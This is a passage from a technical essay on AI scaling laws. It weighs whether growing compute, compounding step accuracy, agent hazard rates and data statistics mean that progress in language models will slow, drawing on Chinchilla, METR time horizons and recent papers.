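Ten years of linear growth remove 31% of the excess, which is slightly less than a single year of twelvefold growth removes. The corrected exponent of 0.178 raises the yearly cuts to 18%, 22% and 36%, but doesn't change the contrast between linear and exponential growth.

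Each of these steady percentage cuts is smaller in nats than the last. Starting from Chinchilla's excess loss of about 0.25 nats, fourfold annual growth in compute reduces the loss by 0.047 nats in the first year, 0.038 in the second and 0.007 in the tenth. Whether progress slows depends on how ability responds to loss. Progress is steady if each equal percentage cut in the excess brings the same gain in ability, but it slows, even with compute quadrupling every year, if ability rises in proportion to the nats removed.

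Model size and training data must also grow with compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, the compute-optimal split requires about 1.9 times the parameters and 2.1 times the data each year. After ten years the dataset must be roughly 2,000 times larger, or about 860 times with the corrected constants. Anyone who extends the table for a decade is assuming that this much more text of the same quality, or a substitute for it, will be available.

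### Why a logarithm is not a plateau

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, thinks growth in AI ability is closer to linear than exponential. In his series of LessWrong posts, *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he explains that progress is "logarithmic in resources that are in turn exponentially increasing with time". In his view, observers who expected exponential progress mistake linear progress for a stall. Frequent small releases add to this impression by making it hard to notice how much models have improved over two or three years.

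Nesov writes that logarithmic returns diminish strongly but do not plateau, and that the linear pace of progress slows only as resource growth slows. Even after companies stop raising their spending, chips continue to get cheaper for the same performance, so compute keeps multiplying, though at a lower rate.

Nesov presents this as a description of most benchmarks and of people's impressions, not as a fitted law. He names an exception, the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, which has grown at least exponentially. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When a reader objected that AI's economic value also grows exponentially, Nesov answered that this is normal for any new technology in its early years and need not reflect how fast the models improve.

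A reader of Nesov's 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028* gave what he took to be the standard explanation of why returns continue at all. The world contains a huge number of individually rare kinds of things. After a model has learned those that appear once in every hundred billion tokens, it still has to learn those that appear once in every trillion, and each rarer group takes much more text to learn. This explanation fits a curve that keeps falling, but ever more slowly. It doesn't show that the rarer things are as useful to learn as the common ones, which they would have to be for each tenfold increase in inputs to add the same amount of useful ability.

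Logarithmic growth in ability seems to conflict with Chinchilla's law, because a logarithm has no upper limit but loss has a floor of 1.69 nats. The two are compatible if each halving of the loss above that floor adds the same amount of ability. Ability could then rise without limit as the loss approached the floor. This is mathematically possible but not guaranteed.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a bolder claim in *Three Observations* in February 2025, writing that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. By resources he mainly means training compute, data and inference compute (the computation used to run the model). He added that one can apparently spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains, and that the scaling laws predicting these gains are accurate over many orders of magnitude.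 The published laws support this for loss, but Altman's claim about intelligence is hard to test because he gives no unit for it.

Altman's other observations concern why spending would keep growing. He says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. He also describes the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence as "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

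Much depends on that last claim. Let intelligence be I = ln R, where R is resources. If value grows exponentially with intelligence, as V = e^(kI), then V = R^k, and doubling the resources more than doubles the value only if k is above 1. In the case that worried Ord, where ten times the compute brings five times the revenue, k is 0.7. If value instead grows super-exponentially with intelligence, it eventually outgrows R^k for every k, so sufficiently large investments would always justify still larger ones.

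That would resolve the worry about funding, but *Three Observations* contains no evidence for it, and Altman leads a company that depends on investors believing the claim. Value to society also differs from revenue to the developer. If the price of a given ability falls tenfold in a year, revenue from it stays level only if customers use ten times as much.

### Lu's model of efficiency doublings

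Where Altman explains why people would pay for more resources, Lu, writing in March 2026, asks how much progress a fixed amount of resources can buy. The answer depends on a distinction between two things that people call compute. Logical compute is the arithmetic that a plain reference version of the model would require, with every parameter in use and every number stored at the same precision. The physical burden is the electricity, time and hardware it takes to get the equivalent of that work done. Measured as energy,

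energy = logical compute / efficiency

where efficiency is the number of logical operations per joule. Lu breaks efficiency into four factors that multiply together: the chips, the number formats, the model's architecture and the software that keeps the chips busy.

In Lu's reading, the scaling law concerns only logical compute. Engineers who reach the same loss by storing numbers with fewer digits, or by activating only part of the network for each token, reduce the energy needed per unit of logical compute without changing the law. Diminishing returns then appear as rising energy use. With the original constants, halving the excess loss takes 91 times the logical compute, and therefore 91 times the energy unless efficiency improves. To halve it without using more energy, engineers must double efficiency about six and a half times.

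Lu next lets efficiency double r times a year while the yearly supply of physical resources stays fixed. Adding up the logical compute from every year gives

C(t) = C₀ · [1 + (2^(rt) − 1) / (r ln 2)]

and, from the scaling law,

X(t) / X(0) = [1 + (2^(rt) − 1) / (r ln 2)]^(−κ)

As r approaches zero, the bracket becomes 1 + t, the linear growth in the table above. So the model starts from a world in which nobody spends more each year and nothing gets more efficient, and shows what efficiency adds. With κ = 0.154, ten years leave these shares of the excess:

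| Efficiency doublings a year | Excess left after ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 0.5 (Lu's "Moore-like" rate) | 50% |
| 0.75 | 41% |

The rate of 0.75 comes from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency in one image-recognition task doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Lu's own chart uses a much smaller exponent, 0.063, which leaves 86%, 75% and 69%. This makes efficiency look far less effective than the Chinchilla data suggest.

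Another of Lu's choices has the opposite effect. The formula counts all the compute since the starting year, as if a developer could use a decade's compute to train one model. If developers instead trained each new model from scratch on a single year's compute, halving the excess at the Moore-like rate would take 13 years rather than the ten years the formula gives.

The paper is conceptual, and Lu does not measure r for training language models. The examples range from 0.75 to about 4.1 doublings a year. The higher figure comes from a 280-fold fall over two years in the cost of running models at the level of GPT-3.5, and Lu warns that the two figures are not comparable.

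Lu cites Moore's law as a precedent, noting that nobody derived it from first principles, but chip companies came to expect regular doublings and organised their investment around them. Lu thinks scaling puts similar pressure on AI companies, because each further improvement becomes unaffordable if efficiency stands still. This pressure explains why companies look for efficiency doublings, but it isn't evidence that they will find them. Lu acknowledges that chipmakers had an underlying technology that made repeated doublings plausible for a long time.

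Lu's central claim that continued scaling requires these efficiency doublings is also a little too strong. Compute growth is the growth in physical resources multiplied by the growth in efficiency. Fourfold yearly growth could therefore come from two doublings of efficiency, two doublings of physical resources, or one of each. Once physical resources stop growing, further scaling requires efficiency gains.

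### A constant that falls every year

The same algebra bears on Ord's objection that better algorithms lower only the constant in the scaling law. Suppose physical compute stays at C, and better algorithms divide the compute required for any given loss by a each year. Then

X(t) = K / (aᵗC)^κ = K·a^(−κt) / C^κ

The middle expression describes compute that grows by a factor of a every year, and the right-hand one describes a constant that falls every year, by 16% if a is 3. The two expressions are equal, so lowering the constant every year reduces loss over time exactly as growth in compute would. In the Forethought essay, Ord treats both kinds of progress alike in his own estimate of twelvefold growth in effective compute, and attributes about 40% of the gain to algorithms.

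In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues against the idea that computational complexity will keep AI weak. Gwern writes that arguments for this idea leave out additional resources, constant factors and the possibility that a small advantage in intelligence brings disproportionately large benefits.

Ord is still right that the exponent has not changed. No matter how long algorithms have been improving, halving the remaining excess loss takes another 91-fold increase in effective compute.

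Nesov raises a harder objection to the compounding argument. He thinks most algorithmic improvements apply to whatever developers are building at the time and stop mattering a few years later. If so, forecasts that multiply the yearly gains together greatly overestimate progress. He compares this to a farm that grows ten times more apples one year, ten times more oranges the next and ten times more pears the year after. The farm's total fruit output has risen less than a thousandfold, and only tenfold if it began with equal amounts of each.

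Another LessWrong user replied that most known improvements do carry over to larger models, citing the transformer architecture, Chinchilla's balance of model size and data, and probably reinforcement learning for reasoning. These are good examples, but people remember them because they lasted.

The disagreement matters a lot over a decade. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates that put the yearly gain at roughly threefold to fourfold. If only half of each year's threefold gain lasts, measured on a logarithmic scale, effective compute grows 243-fold over ten years instead of about 59,000-fold.

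### What the position concedes

Everyone in this dispute can accept the same equations. In the Forethought essay, Ord describes the yearly quadrupling of infrastructure as a logistical feat but, for most people, a cost. In the Tremlett and Ord thread, he added that exponentially growing inputs may be masking fundamental deficiencies in the learning algorithms, and that such growth "can't continue forever". The growth argument does not rebut that last point. It shifts the question from whether returns diminish to how long developers can keep multiplying their inputs.

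Nesov accepts that progress would slow if compute growth did. In *Slowdown After 2028*, he estimated that the compute of leading training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, and that this would fall to about 1.4-fold once companies could no longer raise their spending. If excess loss scales as compute to the power −κ, with κ = 0.154, it would then fall by about 5% a year instead of 18%.

Nesov's more recent posts describe the slowdown in terms of model size. He roughly estimates that developers could build models of about 2 trillion parameters in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and will be able to build models of 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. He suggests that each tenfold step might bring a similar amount of qualitative progress. These are one person's guesses about figures that companies mostly keep secret. If they are right, each step will bring about as much progress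 as the one before it, but the steps will take one year, then two, then four.

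## The case that small reductions in loss buy large gains in ability

Some optimists accept that loss will fall more and more slowly, whatever happens to compute, but argue that loss is the wrong measure of progress. Customers pay for finished work, and much of that work takes hundreds of steps. A model that makes mistakes slightly less often at each step can finish far longer jobs, so ability could keep growing fast while the loss curve flattens.

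### From step accuracy to task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, put this argument into a formula. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p. They assume that p stays the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake, so one error ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives

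H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Errors per 10,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy on single steps from 99.9% to 99.99% multiplies the feasible task length by ten, even though the gain is only 0.09 percentage points and most people would consider a single-step test finished by then. Each doubling of task length needs a smaller gain in accuracy than the last: from 50% to 70.7%, then to 84.1%, 91.7% and 95.8%.

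Sinha and colleagues adapted their assumptions from a 2023 talk by the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, which included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Optimists stress that improvements compound, using the same algebra that pessimists use to stress that errors compound.

The errors column shows where the large gains come from. When p is close to 1, the formula is nearly H = 0.69/(1 − p), so task length is inversely proportional to the error rate. To go from 99% to 99.9%, the model has to eliminate nine out of every ten of its mistakes, although the change looks small because both percentages are near 100. The formula doesn't account for how difficult that is.

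### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues then measured how accuracy changes over a long task. They gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is one of execution.

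They tested two families of open models, Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4, 12 and 27 billion), and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3 32B, was completing fewer than half its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen to half until about turn 69.

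Larger models lasted many more turns, even though most of the smaller ones had already mastered the single step. The gains did not appear to shrink as models grew. The researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes per family, and four points over an eightfold range can't distinguish a steady gain from a slowly shrinking one.

Accuracy per turn also fell as a run went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant p. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up histories containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, larger models did better, and those above 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell, and increasing model size did not prevent the drop. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it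 occurs because pre-training teaches models to continue a text in the way it has begun.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions and found that more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that small coding models scored 6.1 points lower after seeing their own failed attempt, but seeing solutions to other problems did not lower their scores. The largest model tested, with 7 billion parameters, showed no such drop, so size may help in some settings.

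Hiding old mistakes worked in the running-sum task, where the researchers kept only the most recent turns in view, but those mistakes had broken nothing outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that the same remedy hurts agents acting on a real environment when the effects of their errors remain. For example, if an agent deletes a file by mistake, removing the mistake from its history doesn't restore the file.

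Training models to reason before answering helped more. The Qwen3 models in their "thinking" mode, learned through reinforcement learning, kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The team also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column below applies the formula in reverse.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
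|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without reasoning | 6 at most | 96.3% at most |

GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet differ by about 0.04 points in accuracy per step and fivefold in the length of task they can complete, as the argument predicts. The largest jump in the experiment was from DeepSeek-V3, which completed a handful of steps, to its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, which completed more than 100. That jump is harder to credit to lower loss, because it came from a different kind of training and from more computation per answer.

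A short computer program would do the task perfectly, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. The models also date from 2025. The blog post *AI Hedonic Treadmill* reports a private rerun with 500 turns, in which GLM-4, a 32-billion-parameter model, produced fully correct sums in 93% of runs and the much larger GPT-OSS 120B did so in 49%. The blogger suspected a fault in the service that hosted the models, so these figures deserve little weight.

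Newer models still fail more often on longer tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides tasks at a computer terminal into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%, and after six segments 47% and 16% of their runs, respectively, were still intact. The segment rates are geometric averages, so they compound to roughly these totals by construction, and the agreement doesn't test whether the rate stays constant from segment to segment. In the simulated research projects of *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a strong model solved most short problems but only 8 of the 14 problems with eight stages, while a reference solver solved 13.

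*ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on writing working 3D scenes in code, found that GPT-6 Astra's scores on 13-step sequences were about a fifth of its scores on short ones. Its scores fell much less when it worked inside OpenAI's Codex coding tool. The software around a model can therefore change how well it handles long sequences without changing its loss.

### What a longer task costs in compute

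To connect task length to scaling curves, one needs to know how step errors respond to loss. The simplest assumption is that they fall in proportion to excess loss. Since excess loss shrinks as C^(−κ), task length would then grow as

H ∝ 1/(1 − p) ∝ C^κ

Doubling the feasible length takes 91 times the compute with the original Chinchilla constants, or 49 times with the corrected ones. A tenfold increase, from 69 steps to 693, takes about 3 million times the compute with the original constants, or 400,000 times with the corrected ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption about test questions and finds that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute.

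Compounding thus turns a capped score into an uncapped one, but a doubling still takes just as many resources. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks a model's code every few hours and wants it to be right more often. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, she will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest job the model can finish with a tolerable error rate, so he will benefit from larger models indefinitely.

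Sinha and colleagues suggest that task length may indicate economic value, since employers pay people for their time. If value is proportional to length, the funding problem gets worse, because 91 times the compute would produce work worth twice as much. Ben West raised a version of this point in the Tremlett and Ord thread, but he thought it implausible that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. For example, a system that can be left alone for a month also saves the cost of supervising it. But value would have to rise far faster than length to cover the cost of the extra compute.

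Under this assumption, task length grows about 1.5-fold a year if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. METR's measured time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is about 3.3-fold a year. Matching that through pre-training loss alone would require effective compute to grow more than 2,000-fold a year, or step errors to fall roughly as the cube of excess loss. These figures are rough, and the assumption is doubtful because nobody has shown that step errors track excess loss in any fixed way. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that something besides pre-training loss has been lengthening the tasks models can complete, and the jump from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 shows that post-training could be one cause.

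*Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) also supports this. It estimated time horizons for models answering without written reasoning, using more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. Over six years, these horizons doubled only about once a year, which is closer to the 1.5-fold estimate than to METR's 3.3-fold. GPT-5.5 reached just over three minutes. The comparison is loose because Gould and Ward used questions while METR mostly used software tasks, and because models answering without written reasoning have also benefited from improvements after pre-training.

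*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that the number of reasoning steps four open models could sustain grew as the square root of the network's width. To double the steps, a developer would have to quadruple the width, which would multiply the parameters by about sixteen if the number of layers stayed the same. The researchers chose the constant in their fit by inspection, so this is at best a hint.

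Slower growth in compute would also slow the growth in task length, however large the exponent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth rate of OpenAI's time horizons as proportional to that of its compute, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR likewise expected that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat and that more work on algorithms would partly make up for it.

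### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

In May 2025, Ord arrived at the same compounding formula from METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. With this constant hazard rate, the agent's chance of success declines exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

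Under the model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of one quarter, which Ord considered consistent with the prediction given the noise. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task times from models' results, found a ratio of about one third. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon should reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. Anyone who needs high reliability would therefore see the benefits of compounding much later than the 50% horizons suggest.

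Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, λ sets the overall scale, and k sets how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The estimates for models changed little as the models improved, so the progress had come from λ.

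With k at 0.6, an agent succeeds about 6% of the time on a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 0.1% under a constant hazard. But it does worse on short tasks, and its 99% horizon drops from 1/70 of the 50% horizon to about 1/1,200. Ord warns that these extremes are very uncertain, because METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer.

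The curve's shape also affects how far the hazard must fall to reach a longer task length. On a Weibull curve, halving the hazard at all times multiplies the length by 2^(1/k). Ord wrote in his 2025 essay that dividing the hazard by some factor at all times multiplies every horizon by that factor, whatever the curve, but this is true only when the hazard is constant. The last column below assumes that the hazard falls in proportion to excess loss and uses the original Chinchilla constants.

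| k | Hazard during the task | Gain in length from halving the hazard | Compute needed to double length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | falls | 3.2 times | 15 times |
| 1 | constant | 2 times | 91 times |
| 1.5 | rises | 1.6 times | about 870 times |

A falling hazard would make the compounding argument much stronger, but task length would still grow only about 1.9-fold a year with twelvefold growth in effective compute.

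However, we may not be able to tell from METR's curve whether the hazard falls. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half of tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the rest a half-life of 1,000 minutes. Success would be about 75% on ten-minute tasks and 47% on 100-minute ones. If we fitted a single constant hazard to the ten-minute result, we would expect only about 5% success on the 100-minute tasks. The hazard would seem to fall because the easier kind of task makes up nearly all the successes at long lengths. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's type of curve can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely METR measures the curve.

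Zhao used repeated runs to examine how much of the curve's shape comes from differences between tasks. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, the chance that two runs both succeed would be the square of the chance that a single run succeeds. If each task were either always or never solved, the two probabilities would be equal. Strong agreement between runs thus suggests that differences between tasks explain much of the shape.

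In METR's first data release, the agreement was strong enough to imply, under Zhao's assumptions, that the average hazard does not keep falling within tasks for any of the five frontier models. In the later release, the result depended on how METR obtained the human task times. Zhao also had to assume that a longer task behaves like a shorter one that continues, which these data can't test.

Step-by-step records would be more direct evidence. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so part of this fall must come from runs that had already gone wrong, and the fall overstates how much the chance of a first mistake rose. Accuracy per step rose with model size, but with diminishing returns. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks,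 still lists "whether long-horizon reliability scales at all" among the open questions.

### From loss to test scores

The compounding argument also needs lower loss to produce fewer mistakes on tasks that people care about. Fogelson and colleagues, extending a 2023 argument by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, explain how it might. Suppose an answer is T tokens long, every token has to be right, and the model gets each one right with probability e^(−X), where X is the excess loss. Then

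accuracy = e^(−XT)

For a 100-token answer, accuracy is 0.7% at an excess loss of 0.05 nats, 14% at 0.02, 37% at 0.01, and 90% at 0.001. Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute follows an S-curve, the shape that researchers usually find when they fit benchmark scores. When errors are rare, the error rate is close to XT, so it is roughly proportional to excess loss. The formula treats tokens as independent, and it applies the average loss over all text to the few tokens that decide an answer, which may be much easier or harder to predict than average.

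This S-curve was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". In 2022, researchers described tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did well. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing marking, and that performance improved steadily when answers could earn partial credit. Later work found that changing the metric removes some jumps but not others.

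The cause of the jump matters less to whether AI progress slows than the dispute over it implies. Someone who needs the whole answer to be right benefits from the steep part of the curve even if the underlying improvement was smooth. But each task has only one steep part, so rapid overall progress requires a supply of harder tasks that models are just beginning to solve.

On many tasks, performance doesn't improve smoothly and predictably as loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found such improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

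Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers ran the tests. A reading test called BoolQ showed no trend in one set of models and a clearer trend in another set that covered a wider range of losses. The 39% therefore measures how often a simple forecast works under current practice, not the share of abilities that improve with scale.

Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy on several popular benchmarks from the training budget, without using loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work showing that models with the same training data and the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they split text into tokens.

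Specialised models give conflicting results. *Predict before you train* (2026) found that particle-physics models with lower loss were consistently better at separating signals from background events after further training. In chemistry, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that loss fell steadily with scale while performance on practical tasks varied widely.

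The condition about training data limits what we can infer from the loss of commercial models, because developers often change their data. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama. On the question-answering test CoQA, the dataset that seemed to give more ability at a given loss depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on code. Changing the training data can therefore improve a model's abilities without lowering its measured loss, or lower the loss without improving the abilities that customers want.

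## The case that the curves can be made steeper

The optimistic arguments so far take the slope of the scaling curve as given. Another argument against a slowdown is that researchers can make the curve steeper. On this view, an exponent such as Chinchilla's 0.28 for data only describes how one kind of model, trained in one way on one mix of text, responded to more data, so better methods or better data could raise it.

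### What a steeper curve would save

Suppose a new method raised the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37. (These happen to be the original and corrected estimates for Chinchilla.) Halving the data term would then take about 6.5 times as much data instead of 12 times, and cutting it to a quarter would take about 42 times as much instead of 141 times.

Many improvements lower the prefactor instead. If the data term is B/D^β and researchers cut B to B′, they reach any given loss with

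(B/B′)^(1/β)

times less data, and this saving is the same at every scale. Now suppose they raise the exponent from β to β′ and the old and new curves cross at D₀ tokens. To match what the old method achieves with D tokens, the new method needs

(D/D₀)^(1 − β/β′)

times less data, so the saving grows with scale.

| Data, relative to the crossing point | Saving from a prefactor that cuts data needs threefold | Saving from raising the exponent from 0.28 to 0.37 |
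|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | none |
| 10 | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 3 times | 3.1 times |
| 1,000 | 3 times | 5.4 times |
| 1 million | 3 times | 29 times |

A steeper curve eventually gives a lower loss than a better prefactor does, but in this example only after the dataset has grown about 90-fold. Below the crossing point, the steeper curve gives a higher loss than the old curve, so researchers who test only small models could reject a method that would have done better at full size. Neither kind of improvement lowers the irreducible loss.

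### Where small exponents may come from

Researchers don't agree on why the exponents are so small. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan attribute them to the geometry of the data. They treat training examples as points on a manifold, a surface with one dimension for each independent way the examples can vary. A model does well on a new example if it has seen one nearby. On a manifold with d dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbouring points takes 2^d times as many points, which is twice as many on a line, four times on a sheet and about a thousand times in ten dimensions. The exponent therefore shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Barkeshli and colleagues object that sequences of separate tokens have no obvious manifold, so this explanation may not apply to text.

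Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. Suppose the k-th most common skill appears with a frequency proportional to k^(−a), where a is above 1, and that a model must see a skill some minimum number of times to learn it. With D tokens, it learns roughly the first D^(1/a) skills. The frequencies of the skills it hasn't learned add up to an amount proportional to D^(−(1 − 1/a)), so the data exponent is 1 − 1/a. An exponent of 0.28 would require a to be about 1.4.

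In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) cite the same formula from earlier models of memorisation. They also measured how fast the frequencies of single tokens fall in two text collections, and found *a* to be about 0.94 in both. The formula breaks down for values below 1, so if the skills theory is right, skills must fall in frequency faster than words do. Enoch and Dohmatob's own model predicts the next word from only the current one. In this model, uneven word frequencies limit what a small model can represent even when training is perfect. The predicted curves closely matched experiments on real text.

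Both theories trace the power law in the loss to some feature of the data. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a power law can appear in the loss even when the data contain none. They built a random graph of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links and generated walks across it, choosing a link at random at each step. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. The points all had similar numbers of links, and correlations along a walk faded exponentially, so neither followed a power law. The loss still did, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for dataset size. For dataset size, the best exponential fit had a squared error about 24 times larger than the power law's.

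This experiment also gives the optimists some support. Predicting a random walk requires only a table of probabilities, and the excess loss of a program that fills in the table by counting falls as 1/D, an exponent of 1. The transformers' curve was shallower on the same data, so the exponent depended at least partly on the learning method.

Barkeshli and colleagues then made the task gradually more like language, moving from word pairs to text generated by small transformers and finally to real web pages. The exponent for model size fell from about 1 to about 0.5, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. In another set of runs on web pages, which used a different recipe for setting initial weights and learning rates, the exponent for model size was about 0.35 instead of 0.5. The recipe may explain the difference, but the runs also differed in how much text the models read at a time and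 how many sequences they processed per step.

### An exponent computed from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two measurable properties of a text, with nothing left to fit. Their derivation has four steps. (The β here is unrelated to Chinchilla's.)

1. Tokens that stand close together are strongly related, and the relation fades with distance. At a distance of n tokens, its strength falls as n^(−β).
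2. A model has to detect these relations in a finite sample of D tokens, where random noise has a size of about D^(−1/2). A relation stands out only if n^(−β) is larger than D^(−1/2). The longest context the model can use therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)).
3. More context makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that remains after n tokens of context approaches its floor as n^(−γ).
4. Putting the longest usable context into step 3 gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

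The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β). More data helps because it reveals relations across longer distances. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context the data reveal, so the length of usable context limits its performance. The researchers checked this assumption on predictions made from at most 12 tokens of context, which approached their limits faster than the overall loss fell.

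They measured both properties on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Dataset | β | γ | Predicted data exponent | Data needed to halve the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | about 42 times more |
| WikiText | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | about 140 times more |

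On TinyStories, for example, ten times more data should lengthen the usable context 3.7-fold and remove 35% of the excess loss.

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on samples of different sizes, and the loss fell at about the predicted rate on both datasets. The match could be luck, but the theory also passed a harder test. It predicts how the learning curve for each context length should shift and stretch relative to the others. When the researchers rescaled the curves using only β and γ, the curves fell approximately onto a single line.

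The tests were small, and the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context. Developers now train on trillions of tokens and offer context windows of more than 100,000 tokens. On WikiText the correlations fade in two stages, and Cagnetta and colleagues used only the first. Their exponents are also well below Chinchilla's 0.28 or 0.37. Part of that gap may come from the fitting method, because they appear to have fitted the loss without first subtracting a floor, which makes exponents smaller.

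If the theory holds at full scale, a better network is unlikely to make the curve steeper. The researchers got nearly the same γ from several architectures, and β comes from counting tokens. They suggest that a broad class of deep networks may share the exponent of whatever text they train on and differ only in their prefactors. A developer could still choose text with a higher exponent, which the table shows exists. But simple stories contain much less of what customers want a model to know than an encyclopedia does.

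Cagnetta and colleagues do not claim to have proved a limit for every possible learner. Shallow networks do worse than the formula predicts, while convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, do better on artificial languages with a simple hierarchical structure. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), a survey of what changes exponents, attributes their advantage to a design that matches the languages' structure. Nobody knows whether some other design would match natural language equally well.

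Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, agree that today's exponents are fixed, but they think the networks determine them. They argue that softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, weakens the training signal as predictions approach certainty. The loss then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, regardless of the text used for training. They also argue that loss falls in inverse proportion to a network's width and to its depth. Since the number of parameters grows as width squared times depth, the exponent for model size is also 1/3, and the exponent for compute is 1/6. Halving the excess loss then takes 64 times the compute.

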